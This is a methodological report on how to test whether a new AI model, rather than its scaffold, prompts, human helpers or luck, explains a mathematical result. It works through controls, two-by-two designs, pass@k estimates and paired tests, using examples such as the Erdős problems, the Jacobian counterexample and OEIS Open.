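Testers need to check that a baseline's set-up works before they count its failures. They can do this with a positive control, which is a problem that the baseline has already solved elsewhere, or should clearly be able to solve, run with the same tools, limits and checker as the real problems. If the baseline fails the control, the set-up probably has a fault, such as a tool that the model can't call or a time limit that cuts it off. The nine Erdős statements that Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved in Google DeepMind's system would make good controls for that model.

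It usually doesn't matter if the solution to a control is in the training data, since the control is there to test the set-up. But the control should be about as long as the real task, because a model that can write a ten-line Lean proof may still run out of memory or money halfway through one of 5,000 lines. It is better to use several controls, because even a capable model sometimes fails. A baseline that normally solves each control 90% of the time will fail three in a row by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

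To control for the Lean requirement, a tester could give Sol and Fable 5.1 one of Astra's proofs in ordinary language and ask them to write it in Lean on a $300 budget. If they can't, their zeros may partly reflect difficulty writing Lean. They would probably succeed with problems 74 and 126, whose proofs use elementary methods, but the test may still be worth doing because it would be much cheaper than another full run.

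Giving partial credit in control runs can reveal differences between models that a pass-or-fail score would hide. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 was asked to improve the main result in the first version of a convex optimization paper. It got about halfway to the result in the second version, which was the best possible. If one baseline gets halfway and another makes no progress, both have failed to reach the final result, but the tester has learned something about their relative strength.

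### The Ramsey hypergraph problem

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution to a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The problem came from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who had stated it as a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019. Epoch AI credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with eliciting the solution, which Brian confirmed.

A hypergraph consists of points and groups of points, called edges. The problem is to find a hypergraph with as many points as possible in which every point belongs to at least one edge, but no choice of edges covers more than n points exactly once. For n = 2, three points are possible, with the edges {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Choosing either edge covers two points once, and choosing both covers points 1 and 3 once but point 2 twice. For larger n, Brian knew a construction but believed a better one existed, and models had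 to increase the number of points by a constant factor.

An archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimates that five to ten mathematicians had seriously attempted the problem and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. Someone who saw only these estimates and the announcement might have concluded that GPT-5.4 Pro had an ability no other model had.

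Epoch AI then finished its general scaffold for these problems and ran six models in it, four times each:

| Model and setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

Models from three companies could solve the problem, so the result is poor evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro was better than its rivals. It is somewhat better evidence of progress between generations, because the two older models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed every attempt while their successors sometimes succeeded. But four attempts are too few to be sure, since a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about 32% of the time. The other successful models produced the construction, but Epoch AI didn't check whether they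 could also write a self-contained proof of the general result.

In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro failed both the full problem and its easier warm-up, which asked for a hypergraph with at least 64 points and at most 20 edges in which no choice of edges covers more than 20 points exactly once. Its failure on the full problem is therefore hard to interpret as a baseline, because either the set-up was unsuitable or the model was too weak even for the warm-up.

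The other failure was by GPT-5.4 Pro, the model that later succeeded. According to Garry's List, it had solved none of the open problems when Epoch AI first evaluated it. The report is second-hand and doesn't give the number of attempts, but it suggests that anyone who used that evaluation as a baseline would have underestimated the model.

Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June 2026. In July it removed the Ramsey problem from the benchmark because it judged the problem not notable enough, and it says this judgment doesn't depend on the AI solution. Both decisions make sense for a list of open problems, but they make it harder to reconstruct what earlier models could do. Anyone who maintains such a list should keep failed attempts and removed problems in a public archive.

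### Prompts that give the answer away

A tester who reruns an old model after a problem has been solved knows more than the people who set the original task. If any of that knowledge gets into the prompt, the old model has an unfair advantage. Telling the model that a solution exists may keep it from giving up. Telling it that a conjecture is false saves it from trying to prove the conjecture, which doubles the effort available for disproving it if the model would otherwise have divided its effort equally. Naming the method or the size of the counterexample may remove most of the difficulty.

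FrontierMath Erdős lets every model prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it doesn't reveal which one is true. This mattered for problem 74, where Erdős and his colleagues had expected the opposite of what Astra proved. If a rerun asked Sol to disprove the conjecture, Sol would have a much easier task than Astra did.

The Ramsey prompt did give models a direction by telling them to improve the known bound. This isn't a leak in the same sense, because Brian already thought the problem was at least 95% likely to be solvable as stated before any model had solved it. All six models in the rerun got the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't test whether a model could have worked out for itself that the bound could be improved.

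*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture (2026)* shows how much information a hint can contain. Mathematicians had already proved that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture guarantees that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture is false. The author gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro the news that the Jacobian conjecture was false, then asked it about the possibility of a small counterexample to the Gaussian one. The model found one in four variables without further help. Claude Fable 5 then found one in three variables after seeing that example.

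These are real discoveries, but neither model started from the open question. To learn how much the news about the Jacobian conjecture helped ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro, a tester could run the model several times without that hint. The tester would also need to run Fable 5 without the four-variable example before concluding that it was the better model.

The baseline should get exactly what the new model had, including any hints. If the original prompt told the new model to assume that a proof existed, the old one should get the same instruction. If the original prompt is unknown, testers can first ask both models to prove or disprove the statement, then tell them whether it is true or false, and then, if it is false, give them the size of the counterexample. If the old model succeeds only when given the size, while the new one succeeds with the neutral request, that is good evidence that the new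 model explains the result. Each attempt has to start in a new conversation so that hints don't carry over.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point and whether it reverses orientation. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that another polynomial map can then undo it everywhere.

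The July 2026 counterexample is a map in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse (Fortune, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They note that Levent Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

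To test whether the new model explains the result, somebody would have to give earlier models the original question, and nobody seems to have published a controlled rerun of that kind. In the closest first-hand test, minimaxir (2026) showed 14 models the finished counterexample. Seven confirmed it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Five wrongly rejected it on the grounds that the determinant wasn't constant. MiniMax M3 ran past its length limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information.

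Checking a map is much easier than finding it, so the seven successes don't show that those models could have made the discovery. The test would still work well as a positive control for a rerun, because a model that rejects the right map when shown it might also discard it during a search. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find a counterexample, we could still be fairly confident that it was able to recognise one.

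After the announcement, van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, described a way to find a counterexample using only very elementary mathematics. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of Fable 5. An elementary route makes it more plausible that an older model could have succeeded, but van den Essen already knew the answer when he looked for the route.

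A useful rerun would test Fable 5 again, along with an earlier Claude model and GPT-5.5, which was available when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Each model would get the neutral formal statement already in Google DeepMind's library, with no internet access and no mention of dimension three. If Fable 5 found a counterexample in several of ten attempts and the others found none, the case for crediting the new model would be much stronger. If Fable 5 also failed every time, the neutral prompt might lack something that Mathew or Alpöge had supplied, and testers would need their original conversation to find out what.

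## Separating the model from its prompts, tools and human help

When a laboratory releases a new model, it has often also improved the software around the model and learned to write better prompts. If the new model solves a problem with the new software and prompts after the old model failed with the old ones, either the model or the set-up could explain the success. Testers can separate the two by running both models in both set-ups.

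### The two-by-two design

The design has four cells, one for each pairing of a model with a scaffold. The problems and the budget stay the same throughout. Suppose the models solve these numbers of problems out of 100 (all invented):

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 |
| New model | 14 | 35 |

A laboratory would normally publish only the old model's score in the old scaffold (10) and the new model's score in the new scaffold (35), and readers would see a 25-point improvement between models. The other two cells show that the new model adds only 4 points in the old scaffold and 5 in the new one, while the new scaffold adds about 20 points to either model.

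The same two published numbers could also come from a very different table:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 12 |
| New model | 13 | 35 |

Here the new model alone adds 3 points and the new scaffold alone adds 2, but together they add 25. The other 20 points (35 − 13 − 12 + 10) are an interaction, a gain that appears only when the two are combined. This could happen if the new scaffold lets a model work for two days and only the new model can keep track of its work for that long. In the earlier table, the interaction is just 1 point.

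When there is a large interaction between the model and the conditions, the credit each gets depends on which is changed first. The formula at the start of this report changes the conditions first, so it would credit the new model with 23 points (35 − 12). Changing the model first would credit it with only 3 (13 − 10). Both calculations are correct, so testers should publish all four cells.

Interactions this large do occur, at least outside mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses, which is another word for scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks, two of the harnesses ranked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders:

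| Tasks solved out of 63 | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

Some of the causes had little to do with reasoning. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. Astra usually set its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run when a model keeps repeating the same failed action, and it ended 48 runs of the model Kimi K3 for sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had already finished its design when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses. A model could similarly find a proof but fail a mathematical problem because it misused the tool for submitting it.

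Smaller differences between scaffolds may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On their 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Testers should therefore run every cell of the table at least twice to see how much the scores vary when nothing changes.

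Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often explains as much of the variation in scores as the model does, or more. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The two views are compatible because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. A company's successive models may well be that similar, so anyone testing whether a new model explains a result can't assume that the harness matters little.

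Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons that use either one disclosed harness for every model or a grid that varies both the model and the harness. Using a single harness takes fewer runs, but it only shows how the models rank with that harness. If Li and colleagues had used only OpenHands, they would have ranked Claude Opus 5 above Astra on these tasks.

### Tuning prompts and tools equally

People often write prompts to correct the habits of a particular model. Barreto and Price worded problems to sound easier because GPT-5.2 made little progress on those they described as unsolved. A model without that habit might gain nothing from their wording.

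Research on other tasks suggests that tuned prompts transfer unreliably. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the best prompt templates don't carry over even between models of the same family. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that giving a model a prompt tuned for another one lowered its accuracy on a logical inference test by 1.4% on average. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), transferred prompts improved results on chess puzzles for 31 of 49 pairs of models, worsened them for 16 and made no difference for two. A prompt tuned for another model may therefore help the old model, but probably less than one tuned for the old model itself.

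The number of prompts people try also matters. Suppose one prompt in ten suits a model well. A team that tries 20 prompts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of trying at least one of these, while a team that tries a single prompt has a 10% chance. If a team tries 20 prompts on the new model and only one on the old model, the comparison will favour the new model even if both respond equally well to good prompts.

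Scaffolds need the same care, because a laboratory that develops one alongside its new model may unintentionally handicap its old model. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite evidence that models trained on records from one harness can lose as much as 29 points in another.

To give both models equal tuning, testers can tune them on practice problems that won't appear in the real test. Each model gets the same number of prompt drafts, the same budget and the same staff hours. Some practice problems must be easy enough for the old model to solve occasionally, or the testers can't tell its good prompts from its bad ones. If the same people tune both models, half should start with the old model and half with the new, because they will learn from whichever they tune first. The testers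 then register the chosen prompts and scaffolds before the real run.

A company's own harness isn't reliably the best one for its model. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex was never the best for Astra. The choice of harness also affects how much a model can solve on a given budget. On the command-line tasks, Astra solved 60% in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in another harness at $19.94 per task.

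### OEIS Open

*OEIS Open* tested several models in one simple scaffold, then changed the scaffold for some of them. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built it in August 2026 from the 492 conjectures about integer sequences that Tsoukalas and colleagues had translated into Lean. Models had to prove each conjecture or its negation.

In the basic scaffold, the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its tools are a command line, a text editor, and a display of the time and tokens left. It can also use Lean, a computer algebra system and Python, but has no network access. An attempt ends when the model resolves the conjecture or reaches a limit, usually the spending limit.

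Adamczewski ran three models once on the full list with a limit of $50 per conjecture. He also ran five models on OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200:

| Model | Full list, $50 limit | Lite, $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not run | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (147 of 492) | Between 36% and 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | Between 36% and 41% |
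| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28% to 29% |

The ranges cover a basic version of the scaffold and two others. One added the same offline library of papers that FrontierMath Erdős uses. The other let the model delegate work to subagents and keep a lasting memory and a to-do list. Neither improved the scores. Fable 5 and Sol ran only in the basic version.

Fable 5 and Sol, both from the newest generation at the time, led Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by only a few points. Adamczewski concludes that they were not a qualitative jump in autonomous proving on this benchmark. A score near 40% on 100 conjectures has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead could be partly luck.

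#### What extra spending bought

Adamczewski recorded how much each model had spent when it resolved each conjecture, which let him estimate its score at any smaller budget. The solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. At that rate, doubling the budget adds about 3 points, which is comparable to the gap between model generations. The estimates are imperfect because the models could see their budgets and might have worked differently with smaller ones.

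Adamczewski expects the best current models to resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures (44%) at $200 each, up from 147 (30%) at $50. The budget isn't the only difference, because the 147 came from Opus 4.8 and the 216 is based on Fable 5's score. Based on the spending curve, going from $50 to $200 should add only about 6 of the 14 percentage points. The newer model and chance would have to account for the rest.

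#### How much attention the conjectures had received

Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry in the encyclopedia lists no links or references. The conjectures came from 127 people, but Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of them. These figures are only a rough guide, since a paper can cite a sequence without mentioning the conjecture about it.

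This may partly explain why the library made no difference. A collection of papers can't help much with a question that nobody has written about, but it might help with famous problems. The result therefore shows that these models didn't need the library for this list, but it provides little evidence about whether the library would help with something like the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

The list also contains at least one statement that is trivially true. Neil Sloane conjectured in 2016 that a sequence matches another shown in a published figure, apart from a shift in numbering. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof is immediate. Adamczewski used the formal statements without checking them further, and argues that these errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. Such errors would matter more in a comparison with a team that had reviewed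 its results.

### The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas and colleagues had already run AlphaProof Nexus, their full proof-search system, on the same 492 conjectures, and it resolved 44 (9%). Adamczewski's much simpler scaffold resolved 147 (30%) with Opus 4.8. He presents this as support for giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them.

That may be good advice, but the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold. In the two-by-two table, it fills only opposite corners:

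| | AlphaProof Nexus | Simple loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | Not run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not run | 30% |

*OEIS Open* notes that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, about three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.8. The newer model could explain the whole difference in results. If the elaborate scaffold was better, the newer model's advantage could be larger than that difference.

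The two teams also counted successes differently. Tsoukalas and colleagues made their system prove small test statements about the first few terms of each sequence before it attempted the conjecture. They counted only proofs that people had reviewed and found to be correctly formalized and new. Adamczewski relied on an automated checker. When he rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with the Comparator program, its total fell from 147 to 144, so the choice of checker explains very little of the gap. The effect of the human review is unknown. Tsoukalas and colleagues have released only 38 proofs, so outsiders can't recheck all 44.

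Opus 4.8 and AlphaProof Nexus both cost roughly $10 per resolved conjecture, but these averages leave out the failed attempts. If all 345 of Opus 4.8's failed attempts reached the $50 limit, the full run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. Without the same figure for AlphaProof Nexus, it is unclear whether the two systems had similar total budgets.

The most useful missing run is Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple loop, with a $50 limit and the same checker. Epoch AI's code is public and can run any ordinary language model, so outsiders could do this as long as Google still offers Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would cost at most $24,600 on the full list or $5,000 on Lite. A score of 10% would mean that the newer model explains nearly all of the difference between 9% and 30%, while a score of 25% would mean that the simpler scaffold explains most of it. Running Opus 4.8 in AlphaProof Nexus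 would show whether the model's effect depends on the scaffold, but Google DeepMind would probably have to do that run.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the nine resolved Erdős statements, the simplest version of Google DeepMind's system matched the full one with Gemini 3.1 Pro but resolved none with either of two smaller models. This is some indirect evidence that the model mattered more than the scaffold for those nine. The test was somewhat unfair to the smaller models, because the team had chosen the statements from Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes. The scaffold still affected the cost, since the full system was two to five times cheaper than the simplest version on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

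### Recording human help

Testers can treat human help as another part of the set-up. They need to record it while the work is going on, because people soon forget which suggestions came from them and which came from the model. The main kinds of help call for different records and different treatment of the old model:

| Help | What to record | How to treat the old model equally |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who chose it, and why they thought AI might solve it | Run it on the whole list |
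| Hints | The exact words and when the model received them | Give it the same hints |
| Suggested retries | The strategy and the earlier attempt it came from | Suggest the same strategy |
| Choosing among drafts | Every draft and the reason for the choice | Allow as many drafts, with a judge who doesn't know which model wrote them |
| Repair after expert comments | The comments, and the proof before and after | Give it as much expert time |

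Choosing among drafts can greatly change the result. If each of five drafts has an independent 20% chance of being correct, and an expert always recognises a correct one, the submitted answer will be correct 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a draft chosen at random.

A conversation is harder to repeat, because a comment such as "your third lemma is wrong" is useless to an old model that wrote a different third lemma. Testers can instead give each model a human helper, with the same instructions and the same amount of time, say two hours per problem. Helpers shouldn't know which model they are working with, and the two models should have different helpers on any given problem so that no helper can pass an idea from one model to the other.

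#### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

OpenAI's model had help from both staff and ChatGPT in its entry for the first batch of First Proof, in February 2026. The rules barred mathematical input from people (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI describes its supervision as limited, but reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some answers, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and in some cases chose the best of a few attempts.

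OpenAI was still training the model when James Lee, a researcher there, tried it on the problems over a weekend, and it solved problems 9 and 10. Lee described watching the model "get tangibly smarter day by day" as training continued. By OpenAI's estimate, it solved at least three more problems during that time, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

The later versions were probably better, but by then the staff had also learned more about which strategies were worth retrying. If OpenAI kept a copy of the model from the first weekend, it could separate these two explanations with another two-by-two test. It would run that copy and the final version on the same problems, each with and without the suggested strategies. If the early copy solved problem 4 when given the right strategy, the extra training would explain much less of the success.

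Comparing OpenAI's results with the organisers' own trials doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Howlett reports that the models the organisers tried produced correct proofs for only two problems, 9 and 10, and that a nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed. OpenAI considered five of its answers likely to be correct, having lost confidence in a sixth. Its higher count could come from a better model, but also from retries, expert comments and choosing among drafts.

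OpenAI disclosed more about human help than most laboratories do, but its account is not a complete log. It added an appendix with prompts that "aim to simulate" the staff's manual interactions, which shows the kind of help the model got but not which problems got it or how often. The organisers of First Proof ran the systems without human input in the second batch, which avoided this problem.

A disclosure can be short and still show what the model contributed. In August 2026, the mathematicians Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger published a solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, an inequality about matrices. As *From Solvers to Research* summarises their statement, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro explored strategies and supplied the lead, while the mathematicians developed, verified and wrote the final proof. Because no model wrote the final proof, a test of the model should check whether earlier models would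 have found the same lead.

### When using tools is part of the ability

Separating a model from its tools too strictly can hide the improvement that a laboratory is claiming. Research takes a long time, and a model that can use tools coherently for 16 hours is more capable than one that can't. If testers put both models in a scaffold that stops them after an hour, they won't see that difference. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the models in FrontierMath Erdős the literature library and the more complex agent, even though neither had helped on OEIS Open, because future models might use them better.

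A scaffold may also add abilities that the model lacks, as well as draw out those it already has. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure but not represent the whole computation by itself. For some long problems, it may therefore make little sense to ask what the model could do alone.

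The argument applies to the second invented example but not to the first. In the second, the old model solves at most 12 problems with either scaffold, while the new one solves 35 with its better scaffold. Only the new model can make good use of the new tools, so most of the gain can fairly be credited to the model. In the first example, the old model solves 30 problems with the new scaffold, and the new model solves only 5 more, so the laboratory has built a better scaffold.

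An attribution claim of roughly this form survives the objection: the new model solves problems that the old model rarely solves even in its own best set-up, when both get the same budget, human help and effort to find a good set-up. This comparison credits the new model for skill with tools and the ability to work for a long time, but not for a scaffold that would have helped the old model just as much.

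Comparing each model in its best scaffold can also resolve results that seem to conflict. In Li and colleagues' command-line tests, Claude Opus 5 led Astra by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trailed it by 19 in PI. Their best scores across scaffolds were close, at 36 for Claude Opus 5 and 38 for Astra. Testers should use the practice problems to choose each model's scaffold, because choosing after seeing the real scores favours whichever model they tried in more scaffolds.

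When people guide a model, the claim about the model has to be narrower, because an expert's idea isn't part of the model, although the ability to build on it is. If staff suggest a strategy, as OpenAI's staff did for some of the First Proof problems, the claim to test is that the newer model could turn that strategy into a proof and an older one couldn't. Testing this requires giving the older model the same suggestion and the same amount of staff time.

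## Counting attempts and testing the difference

Two equally good models can get different scores on the same problems with the same budget and set-up, because a model may solve a problem in one attempt and fail in the next. Testers therefore need to estimate how often each model solves a problem and know how many attempts it takes to tell two solve rates apart. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none, but each model had only one attempt per conjecture.

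### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts on a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20%. If its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When a laboratory announces a success without saying how many attempts it made, readers can't fairly compare that success with a single attempt by an older model.

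Testers estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The usual estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on the code-writing model Codex, is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every set of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only failures.

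In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki describes a good case for this formula. A language model attempted a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry that takes seven conceptual steps. It made 11 independent attempts under identical conditions and got the right answer once. The estimated pass@1 is 1/11, or 9%, and the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 252/462, or 45%.

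Putting the observed rate of 1/11 straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. For five attempts, it gives only 38%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, for the related probability that all k attempts succeed, that this shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement. For pass@k, this means it can draw the same failure twice.

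The estimator needs at least k attempts on each problem, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and it is very noisy when k is close to the number of attempts. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times k attempts. That advice is for averages over a whole benchmark, and a single problem needs more attempts. Even with 11 attempts, an exact 95% confidence interval for the solve rate on Naskręcki's problem runs from 0.2% to 41%.

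### The repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra

Counting both the official run and the additional attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom made, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 83% | 100% | $405 and $1,384 |
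| 548 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | $617 |

For problem 1, there are six ways to pick two of the four attempts, and only one picks both failures, so the estimated pass@2 is 5/6. The estimated pass@3 of 100% on problems 548 and 571 is weak evidence that Astra would reliably solve them in three attempts. Astra made three attempts on each and one succeeded, so the only possible set of three includes the success. If its true solve rate is one in three, its real pass@3 is about 70%.

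Pass@k also requires every attempt to take place under the same conditions, which these did not. But all ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four successes on the other three problems cost more. If Astra had worked the same way under the official limit, it would have succeeded in all ten attempts on the first two problems and in none of the ten on the others. Its official score of two was therefore probably not luck, and a repeat under the same rules would most likely give two again.

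To get a single figure for several problems, testers should estimate pass@k for each problem and average the estimates, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Pooling the attempts overstates the benefit of a second attempt because it treats the failures as evenly spread over all the problems, when they are concentrated on the hard ones. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 20 attempts in the table, which would give a pooled pass@2 of 92%, but the average of the five separate estimates is 83%.

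### What a few failures rule out

If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its solve rate is the highest rate at which that many failures would still have a 5% chance of happening. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the solve rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

For more than about 20 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation.

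GPT-5.6 Sol failed its only attempt at problem 74, which is compatible at this confidence level with a solve rate of up to 95%. The older models that failed all four attempts at the Ramsey hypergraph problem might still solve it half the time. Such high rates aren't necessarily likely, but the failures alone don't rule them out. A tester who believes that the true rate is near zero must be relying on something else, such as the model's record on similar problems.

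In its announcement of the benchmark, Epoch AI suggests that if a later model fails on a problem an earlier one solved, this is presumably some evidence that the later model is weaker at mathematics. That is reasonable for problem 74, which Astra solved every time, but much less convincing for problem 571, because Astra failed in two of its three attempts.

Failures on many problems together can be more informative than failures on one. Astra made 172 attempts at the 56 conjectures that it tried more than once and never resolved. For any one of them, three failures leave an upper bound of 63% on Astra's success rate per attempt. But it's very unlikely that many of the 56 are problems that Astra can solve a third of the time. Three attempts would find a solution to such a problem about 70% of the time, and Astra found solutions to two problems that seem to be of this kind, 548 and 571. That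 suggests the list had about three such problems and Astra missed one.

### Testing a score of two to nothing

Two runs of the same model can differ as much as two models do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's scaffold. Each run solved six problems, but only four were solved in both. If the second run had come from a newer model, its developer could truthfully have announced that it solved two problems its predecessor had failed. In the web-app comparison, GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a difference Epoch AI called not statistically significant.

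A paired test compares two models problem by problem and uses only the problems that exactly one of them solved. If Astra and Sol were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each such problem. Astra resolved two conjectures that Sol didn't, and Sol resolved none that Astra didn't. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally good. Here, that is the chance that the same model would resolve both conjectures, so the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. The other 66 conjectures don't affect the result, because neither model resolved them.

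Even the score of three to nothing, obtained when both models are allowed about the same number of tokens, gives a p-value of 0.25. Five to nothing gives 0.06 and six to nothing 0.03. For a single run of each model to give a p-value below the customary 0.05, the new model has to resolve at least six conjectures that the baseline doesn't, and miss none that the baseline resolves. On this list, that would mean a score of about 9%.

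Using all five models gives a more impressive figure. If the models were equally good and only one resolved each conjecture, the probability that it was Astra both times would be (1/5)², or 1/25.

This 0.04 is also weak evidence that Astra was needed. The calculation assumes that the two conjectures are independent, but a model that is good at elementary combinatorial arguments might have an advantage on both. It also assumes that somebody would have picked Astra beforehand. That seems fair, since Astra was the newest model, but the chance that some model would be the sole solver of both is 20%, five times as high.

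More importantly, this result makes it unlikely that all five models were equally good, which hardly anybody believed. If Astra and Sol were equally good and the other three had no chance, Astra would still be the sole solver of both conjectures a quarter of the time, given that each had exactly one solver. Most readers of an announcement care about whether Astra is better than Sol, and the result is quite compatible with it being no better.

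### Leaving out the discovering attempt

Testers can get a much clearer answer by running repeated attempts on the problems that a new model solved, as long as they leave out the attempt that produced the discovery. Counting that attempt can greatly inflate the new model's solve rate.

Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of 60 conjectures, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. It will solve about nine of them at least once. On those nine, its observed solve rate will average 35%, seven times the true rate, because that average leaves out the conjectures it failed to solve on all three attempts.

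Removing the success but keeping the failures that came before it understates the success rate, since those attempts were failures by definition. It is best to count only attempts that began after the discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom don't give the order of Astra's attempts, so the best available correction is to remove one success from each problem. This leaves 5 successes in 5 attempts on problem 74, 3 of 3 on problem 126 and 1 of 3 on problem 1. It leaves 0 of 2 on problems 548 and 571, so these attempts don't yet show that Astra can repeat either proof.

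A baseline failure from the original run counts as much as one from a new run if testers chose the problem only because the new model solved it and would have kept it regardless of the baseline's result.

### Planning and pricing a rerun

Problem 74 is the cheapest place to start because Astra solved it every time. Suppose Sol makes two new attempts and both fail, so that the two models together have six successes and two failures. If the models were equally good, any two of the eight attempts would be equally likely to be the failures, and there are 28 ways to pick two. The chance that both failures would be Sol's, which is the p-value in Fisher's exact test, is therefore 1/28, or about 0.04. Excluding the attempt that found the result leaves Astra with 5 of 5 and raises the p-value to 1/21, just under 0.05. Two attempts at the $300 limit would cost $600.

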